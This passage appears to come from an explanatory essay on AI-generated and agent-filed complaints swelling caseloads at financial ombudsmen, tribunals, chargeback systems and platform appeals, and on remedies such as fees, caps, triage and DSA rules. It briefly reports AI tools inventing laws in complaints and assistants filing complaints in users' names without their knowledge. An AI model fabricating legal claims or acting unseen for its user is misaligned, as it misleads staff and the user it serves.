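- The Australian Financial Complaints Authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier, and has seen more AI use. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* reports that some complaints rely on irrelevant or inaccurate material.
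- Australia's workplace tribunal partly blames AI-assisted claims for a 70% rise in its workload over three years, according to The Next Web.
- The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service is seeing delays from complaints that cite invented laws, writes Lipson, in *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*.
- South Korean insurers have to answer every allegation in a complaint, however the customer wrote it, according to The Korea Times (2026).

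In the last two examples, AI-written text makes cases longer as well as more numerous. A customer can use AI to add ten doubtful legal arguments with no extra effort, and staff must check each one.

Chatbots can increase the number of complaints just by telling people where to complain. The European Ombudsman (2026), which investigates complaints about EU institutions, received 54% more complaints in 2025 and believes this is partly because AI tools recommended the office. Its inquiries rose by only 19%, perhaps because many of the new complaints gave it nothing to investigate or because it lacked the staff to open more inquiries.

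The evidence on payment disputes is weaker. Landes reports in *Visa Just Unleashed AI to Fight the 106 Million Chargebacks* that Visa handled 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. Agents couldn't have filed disputes for most of that period, so the rise is not evidence that they do. Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk* (2026) offers a forecast rather than a count, and the forecast comes from a company that sells dispute management. Still, the incentive to automate is clear. According to CardRates, each dispute costs a US financial institution about $9 to $10, and an agent could probably file one for a few cents.

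Agents are just as well suited to mass reporting, in which many accounts report one person's posts to get them removed, but none of these cases documents agents doing it.

### What the right to complain requires

Discarding anything that reads like AI could reject legitimate complaints. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) notes that AI helps vulnerable people put a complaint into words. It also lists typical signs of AI writing, such as very formal language and a rigid structure, but many lawyers' letters show the same signs.

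The EU's Digital Services Act limits how online platforms, such as social networks, can reduce their appeals workload. It lets users complain if a platform removes their post, suspends their account or rejects their report. It doesn't apply to curl's security reports or to card disputes. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the main duties. A platform must give complainants a reasoned decision without undue delay, so it can't suspend appeals for a month. It must also reverse its original decision if the complaint justifies it. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform can't rely on automation alone to make them.

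**Deposits and fees.** Senders who would lose a deposit over a baseless report have a reason to check it first. In the curl example, a deposit of just over $5 would make reports with a 1% chance of earning $500 unprofitable, while someone with a 15% chance would still expect to make about $70 per report. Stenberg rejected charging reporters because international payments and refunds would create more work and put off some honest people. The law is a bigger obstacle to charging for appeals. *Content moderation*, an unofficial summary of the Act, notes that complaints must be free, and even a refundable deposit is hard to reconcile with that.

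Extra steps can be worse than a fee, because an agent can easily click through them while a tired or confused person may give up. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026) reports that since February, people complaining to the CFPB about credit reports have had to click through three more pages, which consumer advocates expect to reduce complaints. The CFPB now also requires people who open online accounts to verify a mobile number, and third parties to disclose their involvement. Disclosure is the better rule for honest agents, because it lets them file while showing whose complaint it is.

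**Reputation.** Stenberg would like to set conditions such as a minimum account age before someone can submit a report. But most of curl's reports come from people who have never sent one before, so a strict rule would exclude many useful reporters. Such a rule would be worse for appeals, since a customer whose account is wrongly suspended on its first day has no reputation yet. A team can still use reputation to decide which reports to read first, as long as newcomers' reports don't wait indefinitely.

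**Caps per person.** Suppose 120 cases arrive each day, including four from each of ten people. A cap of one case per person per day would cut arrivals to 90 and bring the average time back to 2.4 hours once the backlog was gone. If the 120 cases came from 120 people, the cap would not reduce arrivals, so it is a poor way to handle honest demand. The platform also needs a way to stop one person from using many accounts, such as a personhood credential. An agent's complaints should count towards its user's cap. For appeals, a fair cap is one per decision, because a platform that removes five of Ana's posts should let her contest all five.

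**Machine triage.** Software can group duplicates, summarise long complaints and find the rule that applies. Reddit's Rules Hub goes further by automatically enforcing the community rules that moderators select. *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Reddit tested it with about 700 communities before expanding access. For each rule, moderators choose whether the tool sends a suspected violation to their queue, filters it or removes it. They can preview a rule before turning it on and check the logs afterwards.

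Hutchinson notes that automation may lead to more false positives as moderators become less involved, although Reddit promises close human oversight. Moderators also get some of the work back when users appeal wrong removals. If automatic enforcement takes 40 of 120 daily cases off the moderators' queue but produces 15 appeals, 95 cases remain and the average time is 4.8 hours. With 20 appeals, the team is at its limit again. Under the Act, software can make the original removal, but it can't decide the appeal alone. A platform should count the appeals that each automated rule produces and have people review suspected violations of the rules that produce the most.

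Triage is safest when it reorders cases without closing any. If 20 of the 120 daily cases are urgent, such as stolen accounts, and staff always handle those first, the urgent ones take 18 minutes on average even while the rest of the backlog grows. The team has to judge urgency itself because senders will exaggerate it. LWN quotes Stenberg's complaint that every report sent for curl's bounty was "labeled critical".

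A manager should also watch how long cases wait. Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026) reports that the CFPB will count a complaint as backlogged only after it has waited more than 30 days. By that definition, a team that closes 100 cases a day could have 2,900 waiting and report no backlog.

**Suspending repeat abusers.** The Act requires platforms, after a warning, to stop processing complaints for a reasonable period from anyone who frequently files "manifestly unfounded" ones (Prighter, *Measures and protection against misuse*, 2025). legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms* adds that the platform must assess each case individually. A high volume of complaints is therefore not enough to justify a suspension. Someone who files 100 reports, 90 of them correct, is helping the platform, and a complaint that cites an invented law may still describe a real mistake.

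This rule works best against a sender who keeps one account and repeats obvious nonsense. It does little against plausible complaints, because somebody must read them before calling them unfounded. If an assistant files the complaints, the warning should go directly to its user, who may not know what the assistant has been sending in their name.
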